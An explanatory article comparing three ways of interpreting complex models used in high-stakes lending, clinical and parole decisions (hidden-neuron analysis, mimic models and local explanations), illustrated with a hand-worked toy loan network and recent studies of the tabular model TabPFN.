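# Interpreting complex models in high-stakes settings: hidden-neuron analysis, mimic models and local explanations compared

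## What are the three ways of interpreting a complex model?

Interpretability, often called explainable AI (XAI) in the literature, is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained model turns its inputs into an output, and how to explain this in terms a person can follow. It is needed when a model is too complex to read, especially if the output helps to decide whether someone gets a loan, a treatment or bail. Researchers have three broad ways to interpret such a model, which is called the target model. They can study the internal units of a neural network (hidden-neuron analysis). They can train a simpler model to reproduce the target model's outputs, and read that instead (a mimic model, also called a global surrogate). Or they can explain one prediction at a time, without trying to explain the whole model (a local explanation).

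### When a decision is high-stakes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes high-stakes uses as those that "deeply impact human lives". Its examples include people wrongly denied parole and a pollution model that rated dangerous air as safe to breathe.

Regulators have had to define high-stakes uses more exactly. In memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to treat an AI system as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, health or access to credit. This applies even if a human official oversees the decision. OMB presumes that AI used for diagnosis and treatment, federal loans, bail and parole is high-impact. The list of high-risk uses in *Annex III* of the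 EU AI Act overlaps heavily with OMB's and includes credit scoring, emergency patient triage and estimates of whether someone will reoffend. The Act includes credit scores because, according to its text, they determine access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications.

The memorandum binds federal agencies but not private banks, and the European entry on credit covers only individuals, not companies. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI tools score business borrowers, often without updating their own rules.

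In a loan decision, the lender has to answer for the model as a whole, while a refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change. Rudin's example of what an applicant might be told is that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

A clinician often knows things about the patient that are not in the record. To combine them with a risk score, she has to know what the score is already based on. She also needs a way to tell when a model has learned the wrong thing. Rudin cites a neural network for x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine and has no medical content.

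COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake (about 73 per cent with 130 independent entries). A defendant who cannot see which entries affected the score cannot tell whether a mistake mattered. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

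COMPAS is an imperfect example of a complex model because Rudin believes, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles, although they look much the same to a defendant.

### Tables, trees and networks

Except for those based on X-rays, these decisions mostly use tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as an applicant or a patient, and each named column is a feature, such as income or blood pressure. A column is meaningful on its own, unlike a single pixel in a photograph.

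The traditional model for such data is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can see how it works by reading the weights. Lenders also consider more flexible models because these sometimes predict better. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a Southern European digital lender. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid; guessing gives 0.5.) But the network also widened a disparity. The disparate-impact ratio, a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of other applicants, was 0.67 under logistic regression and 0.58 under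 the network, where 1 is parity. This preprint covers a single lender, but it illustrates why a lender might want both the complex model and a look inside it, since AUC doesn't measure the disparity. Rudin doubts that complex models often predict much better on tabular data, and thinks institutions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough to read directly.

Many flexible models are built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to a case (is the debt above a certain level? has the applicant missed a payment?) to reach a prediction. One small tree is easy to follow. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest pools the predictions of trees trained on different random samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent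 Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, observe that the hundreds of models that make the decision in a random forest are hard to explain as a whole.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. The first layer holds the features, the last gives the output, and the units in between are the hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum z through an activation function. A very common one, ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit the data. Ordinary training does nothing to give a hidden neuron a meaning that a person would recognise. A rule in a decision tree is either true or false of an applicant, as Wang and colleagues note, but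 a neuron's value can lie anywhere on a continuous scale and is hard to tie to one meaning.

### A loan network small enough to work by hand

An invented network makes these parts concrete. It scores loan applications on two features, debt d and missed payments m. Both run from 0 to 2 on a rescaled axis, so m = 1.5 is a position on that axis and not one and a half payments. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

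- unit 1 = max(0, d + m − 1)
- unit 2 = max(0, m − 1)
- score = −1 + 2 × (unit 1) − (unit 2)

The lender refuses the loan when the score is above 0. Each applicant's file also contains a district code r, but it is not an input to the network.

Suppose an applicant has d = 0.5 and m = 1.5. The sum at unit 1 is 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the unit outputs 1. The sum at unit 2 is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. The score is −1 + 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the lender refuses the loan. If another applicant has the same debt but m = 0.5, both units output 0, the score is −1, and the lender approves the loan.

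Real networks are much larger. Even a small one, which Eshbaugh (2025) used in *Faithful to What?* to predict medical insurance costs, has 48 hidden neurons. The loan network's computation is fully visible, so anyone can check whether an explanation of it is right.

### The division into three

The three-way division comes from Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, published at the data-mining conference KDD. They reviewed earlier work on deep networks and found one main fault in each of the three approaches. They then introduced their method, OpenBox, which rewrites certain networks exactly as a set of linear formulas.

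In hidden-neuron analysis, researchers run inputs through a network, record how its hidden units respond, and try to visualise or label what each unit has learned. Some projects in the 2018 review reconstruct an image from the hidden values it produced. Another matches each neuron to the human concept that fits it best, which requires a hard-to-find data set with accurate labels for every concept. Chu and colleagues grant that this work gives useful insight into single neurons, but object that the insight is qualitative and that examining neurons one by one yields little about the whole network that anyone can measure or act on. Wang and colleagues made much the same complaint a year later. The evidence behind this complaint is narrow, though. Nearly all the examples in the review are image networks and one is a language model, so it is unclear how well the approach works on tabular data.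 It cannot be used on tree ensembles, because they have no neurons.

To build a mimic model, a developer runs many rows of data through the target model, records the outputs, and trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short formula, on those outputs instead of the true outcomes. The review also counts compressing a large network into a smaller one, although that leaves the reader with another network to interpret. Chu and colleagues criticize mimic models because a simple model is not guaranteed to have the capacity to imitate a complex one, so a gap remains between what the mimic shows and what the target model does. Rudin adds that a mimic that agrees with the target model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and that if it agreed on every case, its owner could discard the target model and use the mimic instead.

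A local explanation covers one case. LIME, one of the best-known local methods, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's row, runs the target model on each copy, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Other local methods look for a small change to the application that would reverse the decision. Chu and colleagues worry that local explanations can be inconsistent, because two indistinguishable cases with the same prediction may receive very different explanations, and a simple transformation of the input can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

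These objections deserve limited weight. They come from a review that makes the case for a fourth method, and the experiments that followed included only one of the three kinds, local explanation, in the form of LIME. Those experiments used synthetic points and small images of clothing, but no real tabular data.

In practice the choice often depends on access. A hospital or agency that buys a model from a vendor may never see its weights. OMB tells agencies without access to the code, model or data to test by other means, such as sending queries and observing the outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audited clinical risk models through queries alone. The median run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculator tool, and the resulting mimics differed from the target models by 0.126 in log-odds on average, which is at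 most about three percentage points of probability.

| Method | What it needs | What it covers | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-neuron analysis | Internal access to weights and unit values, and rows to run through the network | One unit, or a group of units | A picture, a label or a measurement for the unit |
| Mimic model | Queries, and training data or similar rows to query with; no internal access | The whole model | A readable model, such as a small tree or a formula |
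| Local explanation | Usually queries, and often some data to generate realistic altered rows; internal access for gradient-based methods | One case | A number for each feature, or a change that would reverse the decision |

The last row is qualified because local explanation methods differ in which models they work on. LIME works on any model you can query. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) points out that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, work only on neural networks and other models with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. A tree ensemble's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

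Other authors classify these methods differently. *ReasonX* (2026) sorts them by whether they use the model's internals and whether they describe one case or the whole model. Under that scheme, a mimic model and LIME differ only in scope. Wang and colleagues group both with OpenBox as surrogates and treat hidden-layer work separately. This grouping has some merit, since LIME is a mimic for a small neighbourhood. Some methods also combine the two scopes. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes GLocalX, which merges many local explanations into a single account of the model. The older division remains useful for tables because the difference in scope matters in practice. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, report that local surrogates follow a model's non-linear behaviour but need a lot of computing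 and are sensitive to their settings, while global ones need less computing but do poorly wherever the model's behaviour is complicated.

### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanism

An explanation can be right or wrong in several senses, which are often confused. Accuracy is how closely predictions match true outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the target model's predictions, including those the model gets wrong.

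In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik measured both the accuracy of decision trees that mimicked neural networks and their fidelity, or how often they agreed with the networks. On heart-disease records from Cleveland, the network classified 84.5 per cent of test cases correctly and the tree 81.8 per cent, and the tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent. On a data set about DNA promoters, the tree's accuracy (87.6 per cent) was higher than its fidelity (85.7 per cent). This is possible because the tree is sometimes right when it disagrees with the network.

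A high percentage of agreement can make a mimic seem more faithful than it is. If a target model refuses 15 per cent of applicants, a mimic that refuses nobody agrees with it 85 per cent of the time. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work that calculates fidelity separately for each class when classes are unequal in size. The review also covers measures for numerical outputs, such as mean squared error, and a local version of fidelity that counts only inputs close to the case in question. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rows were used to calculate it.

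High fidelity does not guarantee good predictions either. On the insurance data, Eshbaugh trained a linear mimic that matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where R² is the share of variation a model accounts for and 1 is a perfect match. Against true costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the mimic scored only 0.67. That shortfall is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits and all the scores came from the same rows, the four figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the mimic was not the best linear copy available, or the scores came from different rows. Even so, a mimic may fail to copy the part of the network that made it more accurate than a simpler model.

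A third matter is mechanism, meaning which features the target model reads and how it combines them to produce an output. Fidelity compares only outputs, so it cannot establish mechanism. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well while giving a false account of how the target model made them. A similar gap appears in language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether researchers can explain one model by studying another in its place. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, agreement between the models was 0.719 for the predictions but 0.168 for how much each word contributed. This setting differs from a table of loan applications, and the stand-ins were themselves large models.

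Suppose that loan applicants from one district tend to miss more payments. A mimic could then match many of the loan network's decisions by refusing people from that district, even though the network never reads the district code r. An intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal unit and observing the output, would show that the network does not use the code. If we change only the district code of the applicant with d = 0.5 and m = 1.5 and run the network again, the score is still 0.5.

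## What can hidden neurons reveal about a model trained on tables?

Hidden neurons can reveal what information a network holds at each stage and which of its parts a prediction depends on. But in models trained on tables, researchers have found very few single neurons with a clear meaning. Some techniques only observe neurons while the network runs, while others change a neuron and measure the effect on the output. A neuron can closely track something without affecting the prediction, so observation alone can't establish how the network produces its output.

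### Observing the units

Activation maximisation is a search for the input that makes a chosen unit's value as high as possible. The researcher starts from a random input, uses the gradient to change it in the direction that raises the unit's value, and repeats until the value stops rising. A simpler version is to run existing data through the network and pick out the cases that give the unit its highest values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists the technique among the ways to work out what a component does once researchers have found that it matters.

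Hidden-neuron analysis developed alongside image networks because the result is a picture. If the image that most strongly activates a neuron is full of dog ears, anyone can see them.

In a table, much of this benefit disappears. The row that most activates unit 1 of the loan network, max(0, d + m − 1), is (2, 2), the applicant with the most debt and the most missed payments the scale allows. Any unit with positive weights on both features would peak at the same row, even if it weighted missed payments ten times as heavily as debt. Unit 2 peaks at any row with m = 2, which at least shows that debt plays no part. The search can also get stuck. At (0.2, 0.2) the sum at unit 1 is −0.6, so the unit outputs 0 and still does after any small change to the row, which means the gradient gives the search no direction to move in.

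To label a unit with a concept, a researcher takes cases that people have marked for that concept, runs them through the network, and measures how closely the unit's value follows the marks. With photographs, the concept might be a wheel or a striped texture, which annotators can mark by looking. In a table, the obvious concepts already have columns, so a label that adds information has to come from another source, such as a diagnosis.

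Such a label reflects only a correlation. Unit 2's activation will be higher on average in the district whose applicants miss more payments, so a researcher who used district codes as concepts might call the unit a district detector, although the network never receives the code.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a known quantity from the values inside the network. If it predicts well on new rows, those values contain information about the quantity. A probe can combine several units, whereas a label for one unit describes only that unit. No single unit in the loan network represents debt (d), but unit 1 minus unit 2 equals d exactly for any applicant with m of at least 1. For the applicant at (0.5, 1.5), the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

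A probe for the district would also do better than chance, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe found. A flexible probe may even compute the property itself. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, studied networks that take some known points of a curve and predict others. They fed in waves and trained probes to recover each wave's frequency from the internal values. On one trained network, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.998. On an untrained copy with random weights, it reached only 0.18, but a small neural network used as the probe still scored at least 0.99. A high score from the flexible probe therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to represent frequency.

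### Changing the units

Ablation removes a unit, typically by setting its value to zero, and lets the rest of the network run as before. For the applicant with d = 0.5 and m = 1.5:

| Change | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Remove unit 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Approve |
| Remove unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Refuse |

The refusal depends on unit 1. Missed payments count against the applicant through that unit, and unit 2 only softens their effect once m passes 1. Removing unit 2 therefore raises the score, which would puzzle anyone who had labelled it "missed payments" and assumed that it counted against her. These results are specific to this applicant. For the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), both units are already 0, so removing them changes nothing.

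Activation patching swaps in a value from another input instead of a zero. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differs in some controlled way, copies one internal value from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checks how much of the clean output returns. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, score this as

restoration = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

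so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean output completely.

The clean input is (0.5, 1.5), with a score of 0.5, and the corrupted input is (0.5, 0.5), with a score of −1. Copying unit 1's clean value of 1 into the corrupted run gives a score of −1 + 2 × 1 − 0 = 1, and a restoration of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33. Copying unit 2's clean value of 0.5 instead gives a score of −1.5 and a restoration of about −0.33. The two units change the score in opposite directions, so patching either one alone gives a restoration outside the range from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such values can occur when a patch overshoots or pushes the output the wrong way. It also cautions that a successful patch doesn't prove that the unit is the only cause, and that a failed one doesn't prove it irrelevant. It recommends combining patching with ablation, repeating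 the test on new examples, and patching some unrelated values as a control.

### Rules from hidden units

Well before anyone used activation patching on transformers, researchers interpreted small networks for tabular data by turning their hidden units into if-then rules. Typically, the developer first prunes connections that have little effect, then divides each hidden unit's range into a few levels. The next step is to find rules that predict the output from those levels, and rules that predict each level from the features. Substituting the second set of rules into the first removes the hidden units, leaving rules that predict the output directly from named columns.

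In the loan network, a developer might split unit 1 at 0.5 and prune unit 2. The output rule is then "refuse if unit 1 is above 0.5". Unit 1 is above 0.5 exactly when d + m is above 1.5, so the final rule is to refuse anyone whose debt and missed payments add up to more than 1.5. If applicants were spread evenly over the whole range, this rule would agree with the network on about 97 per cent of them. It would refuse some applicants the network approves, such as the one at (0.2, 1.4), for whom the network's output is −0.2.

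In an early use in lending, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted rules from neural networks trained on three real credit data sets and presented the rules as tables that a credit manager could consult (*Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*).

This differs from Craven and Shavlik's trees, which needed only the network's outputs. Rules built from hidden units more plausibly describe how the network works, but the approach scales poorly. The insurance network that Eshbaugh studied has 48 hidden neurons, so even with just two levels per neuron there are 2⁴⁸ possible combinations, or about 280 trillion, although most would never occur in practice. ReLU networks can also be described exactly by their linear regions, the parts of the input space where the network computes a single linear formula.

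### Looking for meaningful neurons in TabPFN

Much of the recent work on tables concerns TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. This is a pretrained network that uses the labelled rows of a new table to make predictions, without further training. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and the attention heads in its layers control how much information passes from one part of the table to another. Because the same weights are used for every table, there is no particular reason to expect a neuron to represent debt or blood pressure.

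Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons in TabPFN that respond to only one concept. They used emergency-department records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 64 features per visit. TabPFN predicted four outcomes at triage: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two, and admission to hospital. It performed well, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.88. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, from broad groups to single conditions. Knauer and Rodner recorded values from 192 neurons in each of 12 layers, 2,304 neurons in total.

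They computed the mutual information between each neuron and each code, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and used it to rank the neurons for each code. A neuron's surprisal is −log(p), where p is the share of neurons that rank at least as high, so the top neuron of 2,304 gets log(2,304), or 7.74. Its selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. A perfect "grandmother cell" would have a selectivity of 1. These were the best pairs in each task, judged on surprisal and selectivity together:

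| Task | Code | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Only two of the four pairs are statistically significant, and no neuron had a selectivity above 0.73. Even these figures somewhat overstate how closely the neurons match the codes. Surprisal measures rank, not strength, so the top-ranked neuron for each code scores 7.74 even if all the associations are weak. A surprisal of 6.13 is fifth place out of 2,304. Selectivity rises when a neuron ranks poorly for the other codes, which is a strange reason to give it a label. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the significance of their results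 effectively depends on selectivity, and that their test treats neurons and codes as independent, which they are not.

They suggest that the neuron in the admission task may pick up signs of a chest injury from a traffic accident, such as low oxygen saturation. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't alter the neuron to check whether any prediction depended on it. It would be hard to find a similar explanation for congenital malformations, for which the three most closely associated features were earlier stays in intensive care, heart rate and hypothyroidism.

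Their follow-up fixed part of the statistical problem. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) repeated the four tasks but measured the strength of association instead of rank, and compared the results with chance by shuffling the concept labels many times. Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were significantly associated with any code. The best codes were also different: they included depressive episodes, heart failure and obesity, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents, which had come top in the earlier study. The team had also switched to a newer TabPFN with 24 layers and dropped rare codes, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. However, both studies count 24 of the broadest codes, so the two earlier top codes were presumably still tested.

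One of the new neurons, in the first layer, responds to disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance. The table already has a column for these disorders. Because the neuron is so close to the input, it may just be copying that column, in which case a doctor would learn nothing from its label that she couldn't read in the table.

### What probes and interventions add

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN toy data whose formula they knew. When the target was z = a·b + c, a linear probe could recover the product a·b, which was not in the table, from the middle layers. This signal faded in later layers. A probe could recover the final answer at layer 5, while the model's own output step, applied to intermediate layers, produced it only at around layer 8.

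The three researchers conclude that TabPFN computes the formula in order, multiplying before adding, but the timing only weakly supports this. Their probe for the product improved sharply at layer 6, one layer after the answer became readable. In the part of the network that holds the answer, both the product and the answer were readable by layer 5. More flexible probes scored lower, which the researchers took as a sign that the model stores these quantities linearly. But a flexible probe can fit any relationship a linear one can, so it may have scored lower because it overfitted.

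In another experiment, the researchers gave TabPFN many separate data sets of the form z = αx + βy and trained one probe to recover α and β across all of them, but the probe failed. It worked when they merged the data sets into a single table with an extra column showing which coefficients applied, though they suspect it was identifying the data sets rather than recovering the coefficients. A bank that trained a probe on one loan book might therefore have to train a new one for the next.

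Kumar later worked with a different team, whose first author is another Gupta, on intervening in a model rather than reading it. They scored how evenly each attention head spread its attention, from 0 (all on one place) to 1 (spread evenly), and then removed the heads one at a time. "Selective" here means that a head's attention is concentrated, not that it responds to a concept such as a diagnosis. On both of their synthetic data sets, head 0 in the first layer scored 0.22, which makes it highly selective, but removing it had almost no effect. Removing head 2, which was about equally selective and in the same layer, had the largest effect of any head when the target was a·b + c, but that effect was only 0.076 standard deviations.

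Ablation and patching also gave different results on the same data. Patching restored a similar amount through each of the three heads, while head 2 stood out under ablation. Head 2 mattered most at the first layer under ablation and at layer 6 under patching.

Removing the parts of the attention output that carried a and b changed the prediction by up to 37 and 39 per cent. Removing the part that carried c changed it by 1 per cent, and the team calls that part dispensable. This result is hard to accept as it stands, because c contributes as much variance to the target in their data as a·b does, so a model that predicts well must depend on c. Perhaps c reaches the output by another route, which an ablation at one place would miss.

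The team also tried to steer the model. They computed the average internal difference between rows in which the product mattered and rows with b set to 0, and added this difference to new rows. The predictions hardly moved, and adding a random change had just as little effect. The separate probing study had found the product easy to read, so being able to read a quantity with a probe doesn't mean that turning it up or down will correct the model.

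An ablation can mislead because the same part of a model can look vital or nearly redundant, depending on what replaces it. Tabular foundation models stack 12 to 24 similar blocks. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced runs of these blocks with one linear formula, testing eight models on 171 data sets, eight of them clinical. Replacing half the blocks lowered the AUC by a median of at most 0.002. In a harsher test, they kept only one block. The latest TabPFN lost almost nothing when the linear formula replaced the rest, but most models fell to the level of guessing when they deleted the same blocks without replacing them.

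Testing the parts of a model one at a time also does not necessarily show which to keep. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced each block of an earlier TabPFN on its own and found that the first was the critical one. But when they cut the model down to one block, keeping the first lowered AUC by 0.281, while keeping the last lowered it by 0.071.

Networks can also compensate for damage. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped single layers in tabular foundation models and measured how well later layers recovered. Skipping an early layer did permanent damage, but the second version of TabPFN largely recovered when a middle or later layer was skipped. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites theoretical work that may explain why: under some conditions, training spreads predictive power over several components, so others can make up for the loss of one. A small effect from removing a component is therefore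 poor evidence that the component does nothing in the intact network.

The best evidence on real tables comes from Sharma and colleagues, who turned from single neurons to directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons. They ran TabPFN with one data set as its labelled examples, copied in some of the internal values from a run with another data set, and measured how far the predictions moved towards those of the second run. They did this for eight pairs of real data sets with between 5 and 499 features. Copying the values along 64 of the 192 directions, chosen without using any labels, produced 85 to 95 per cent of the achievable effect in seven of the eight pairs. As a control, they copied the same number of random directions, which produced between 6 and 35 per cent. The model therefore uses the chosen directions, but Sharma and colleagues say they did not find out what those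 directions represent on real tables.

### Units with several meanings

A common objection to labelling neurons is that one unit may carry several concepts. In the loan network, for example, unit 1 outputs 1 for the applicant at (0.5, 1.5) and for another at (1.5, 0.5), so someone who saw only its value couldn't tell missed payments from heavy debt.

Knauer and Rodner explain that a network with more independent concepts than neurons can't give each concept a separate direction, so some overlap between concepts may be unavoidable in larger networks. Their most detailed level has 5,684 codes, more than twice the number of neurons they examined.

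The usual response is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the unit values as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. This takes a lot of computing and leaves another model to check. Others think the problem is overstated. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites an essay by Goodfire, an interpretability company, which argues that many individual neurons are already interpretable. The results on TabPFN so far give little support to that view, at least when the concepts are diagnostic codes.

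### Unreliable visualisations

The input that activates a unit most may also be a bad guide to what the unit normally does. Suppose a developer adds 100 × max(0, m − d − 1.9) to unit 1. The extra term is zero unless an applicant has almost the maximum number of missed payments and almost no debt, a corner that covers about 0.1 per cent of the possible range. Activation maximisation now returns (0, 2) instead of (2, 2), so unit 1 appears to detect applicants without debt, even though its output is unchanged over the other 99.9 per cent of the range.

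In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues showed something similar for images by building networks whose visualisations displayed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks behaved on natural images.

It is sensible to look at ordinary cases across the unit's whole range as well as the maximum, and to confirm any interpretation with an intervention. These checks are easy in a table because the rows are short and the columns are named, but they also leave little reason to use the visualisation.

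### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces a behaviour of the whole network. Researchers often present one circuit as the mechanism, but more than one can reproduce the same behaviour. For example, unit 2 is always 0 for loan applicants with m no higher than 1, so a circuit with both units and a circuit with unit 1 alone each reproduce every decision for these applicants.

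Méloux and colleagues counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this without error, each with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Across a series of networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one explanation.

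These are toy networks, though, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which would make sense if it had less spare capacity. In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common for questions on which the model is uncertain and rarer where it is confident. If the same held for credit models, an explanation would be least likely to be unique for applicants near the cut-off, who have the most reason to ask for one.

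Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets someone control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. This works for an engineer who wants to fix a model, but it is less satisfactory for a lender that has to say why it refused an application, since one of the circuits may involve a feature that another leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that a test of usefulness still needs a random baseline and an estimate of uncertainty, because without them a meaningless explanation can look good.

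Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation either, because there may be several equally simple ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can fit the same behaviour, and attributes this to networks storing many concepts in the same units. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter tests, which would require a circuit to account for the parts it leaves out. They also suggest checking an explanation against several criteria at once. Different models can also reach the same result by different routes, as Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found for three tabular models of similar accuracy in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*.

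Some of the variation comes from the method rather than the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits discovered in the same model can overlap little when researchers only resample the data, though part of this may be noise that better estimates would reduce. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and traced their effects on a statement for a regulator. The resulting circuits were not interchangeable, though differently built circuits sometimes carry out the same computation, in which case the choice between them is harmless. A company can therefore use these seven settings to select the circuit that looks best in its file.

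## How is a simple model trained to mimic a complex one, and how closely does it match?

A developer can train a mimic model on the target model's scores, then compare the two models' scores on new rows of data. The match can be very close if each feature affects the target model's score separately, but it is worse if the effect of one feature depends on another. A single fidelity figure may not show where the mimic goes wrong.

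### Training on scores instead of outcomes

Suppose a lender has 10,000 old applications and a network that nobody can interpret. A developer removes the column that records who defaulted and replaces it with the network's score for each application. Recent applications with no known outcome work just as well. An outside auditor can do the same with a proprietary score.

Scores are more useful than decisions for training a mimic model. If two applicants score 0.1 and 3, the lender refuses both, but only the scores show that one was a close call. If the target model outputs a probability p, the developer can convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, while p is limited to between 0 and 1.

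The next step is to choose the type of mimic, often called the student (the target model is then the teacher). It could be a decision tree, a rule list, which is a sequence of if-then rules where the first one that applies gives the prediction, or an additive model, which sums one curve per feature. Training adjusts the student to minimise the mean squared gap between the two models:

mean squared gap = (1/T) × Σ (F(x) − G(x))²

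F is the target model, G is the mimic, and the sum runs over the T training rows. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of 2 counts as much as four gaps of 1.

A flexible student can memorise the scores it was trained on, so the developer measures fidelity on rows held back from training. The square root of the mean squared gap (RMSE) is in the same units as the score. This makes it hard to judge alone, since an RMSE of 0.5 is small if scores range from 0 to 20 and large if they range from 0 to 1. R² corrects for this by comparing the gap with the spread of the target model's scores around their mean:

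R² = 1 − Σ (F(x) − G(x))² / Σ (F(x) − mean of F)²

For decisions, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two models agree.

### From extracted trees to distillation

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 algorithm, Trepan, is an early example of training a tree to mimic a network. When too few real rows reached a branch, Trepan generated artificial ones and used the network's outputs to decide how to split further.

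Later researchers used the same procedure to make models faster. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil called it model compression in 2006, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later called it distillation. They wanted a small model that was nearly as accurate as a large one, whether or not people could read it. In 2016, Che, Purushotham and colleagues again used the procedure to make models readable, distilling networks that predict outcomes in intensive care into trees.

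### An additive mimic of a neural network

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used an additive model as the student instead:

G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here h₀ is a constant, p is the number of features, and each curve hᵢ gives the contribution of one feature at each of its values. In a linear model, all the curves would be straight lines. Tan and colleagues allowed nonlinear curves, building them from splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces) in one version and from many small trees in another. The two versions gave very similar results, and the figures below are for the tree version. The target models were ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

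They compared the mimic with two other ways of drawing a curve for each feature. Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every row, runs the network on the altered rows and averages the outputs, then repeats this for other values. The other method uses Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. It averages a feature's Shapley values over all the rows that share the same value of that feature. Adding up the curves from either method gives a prediction that can be compared with the network's.

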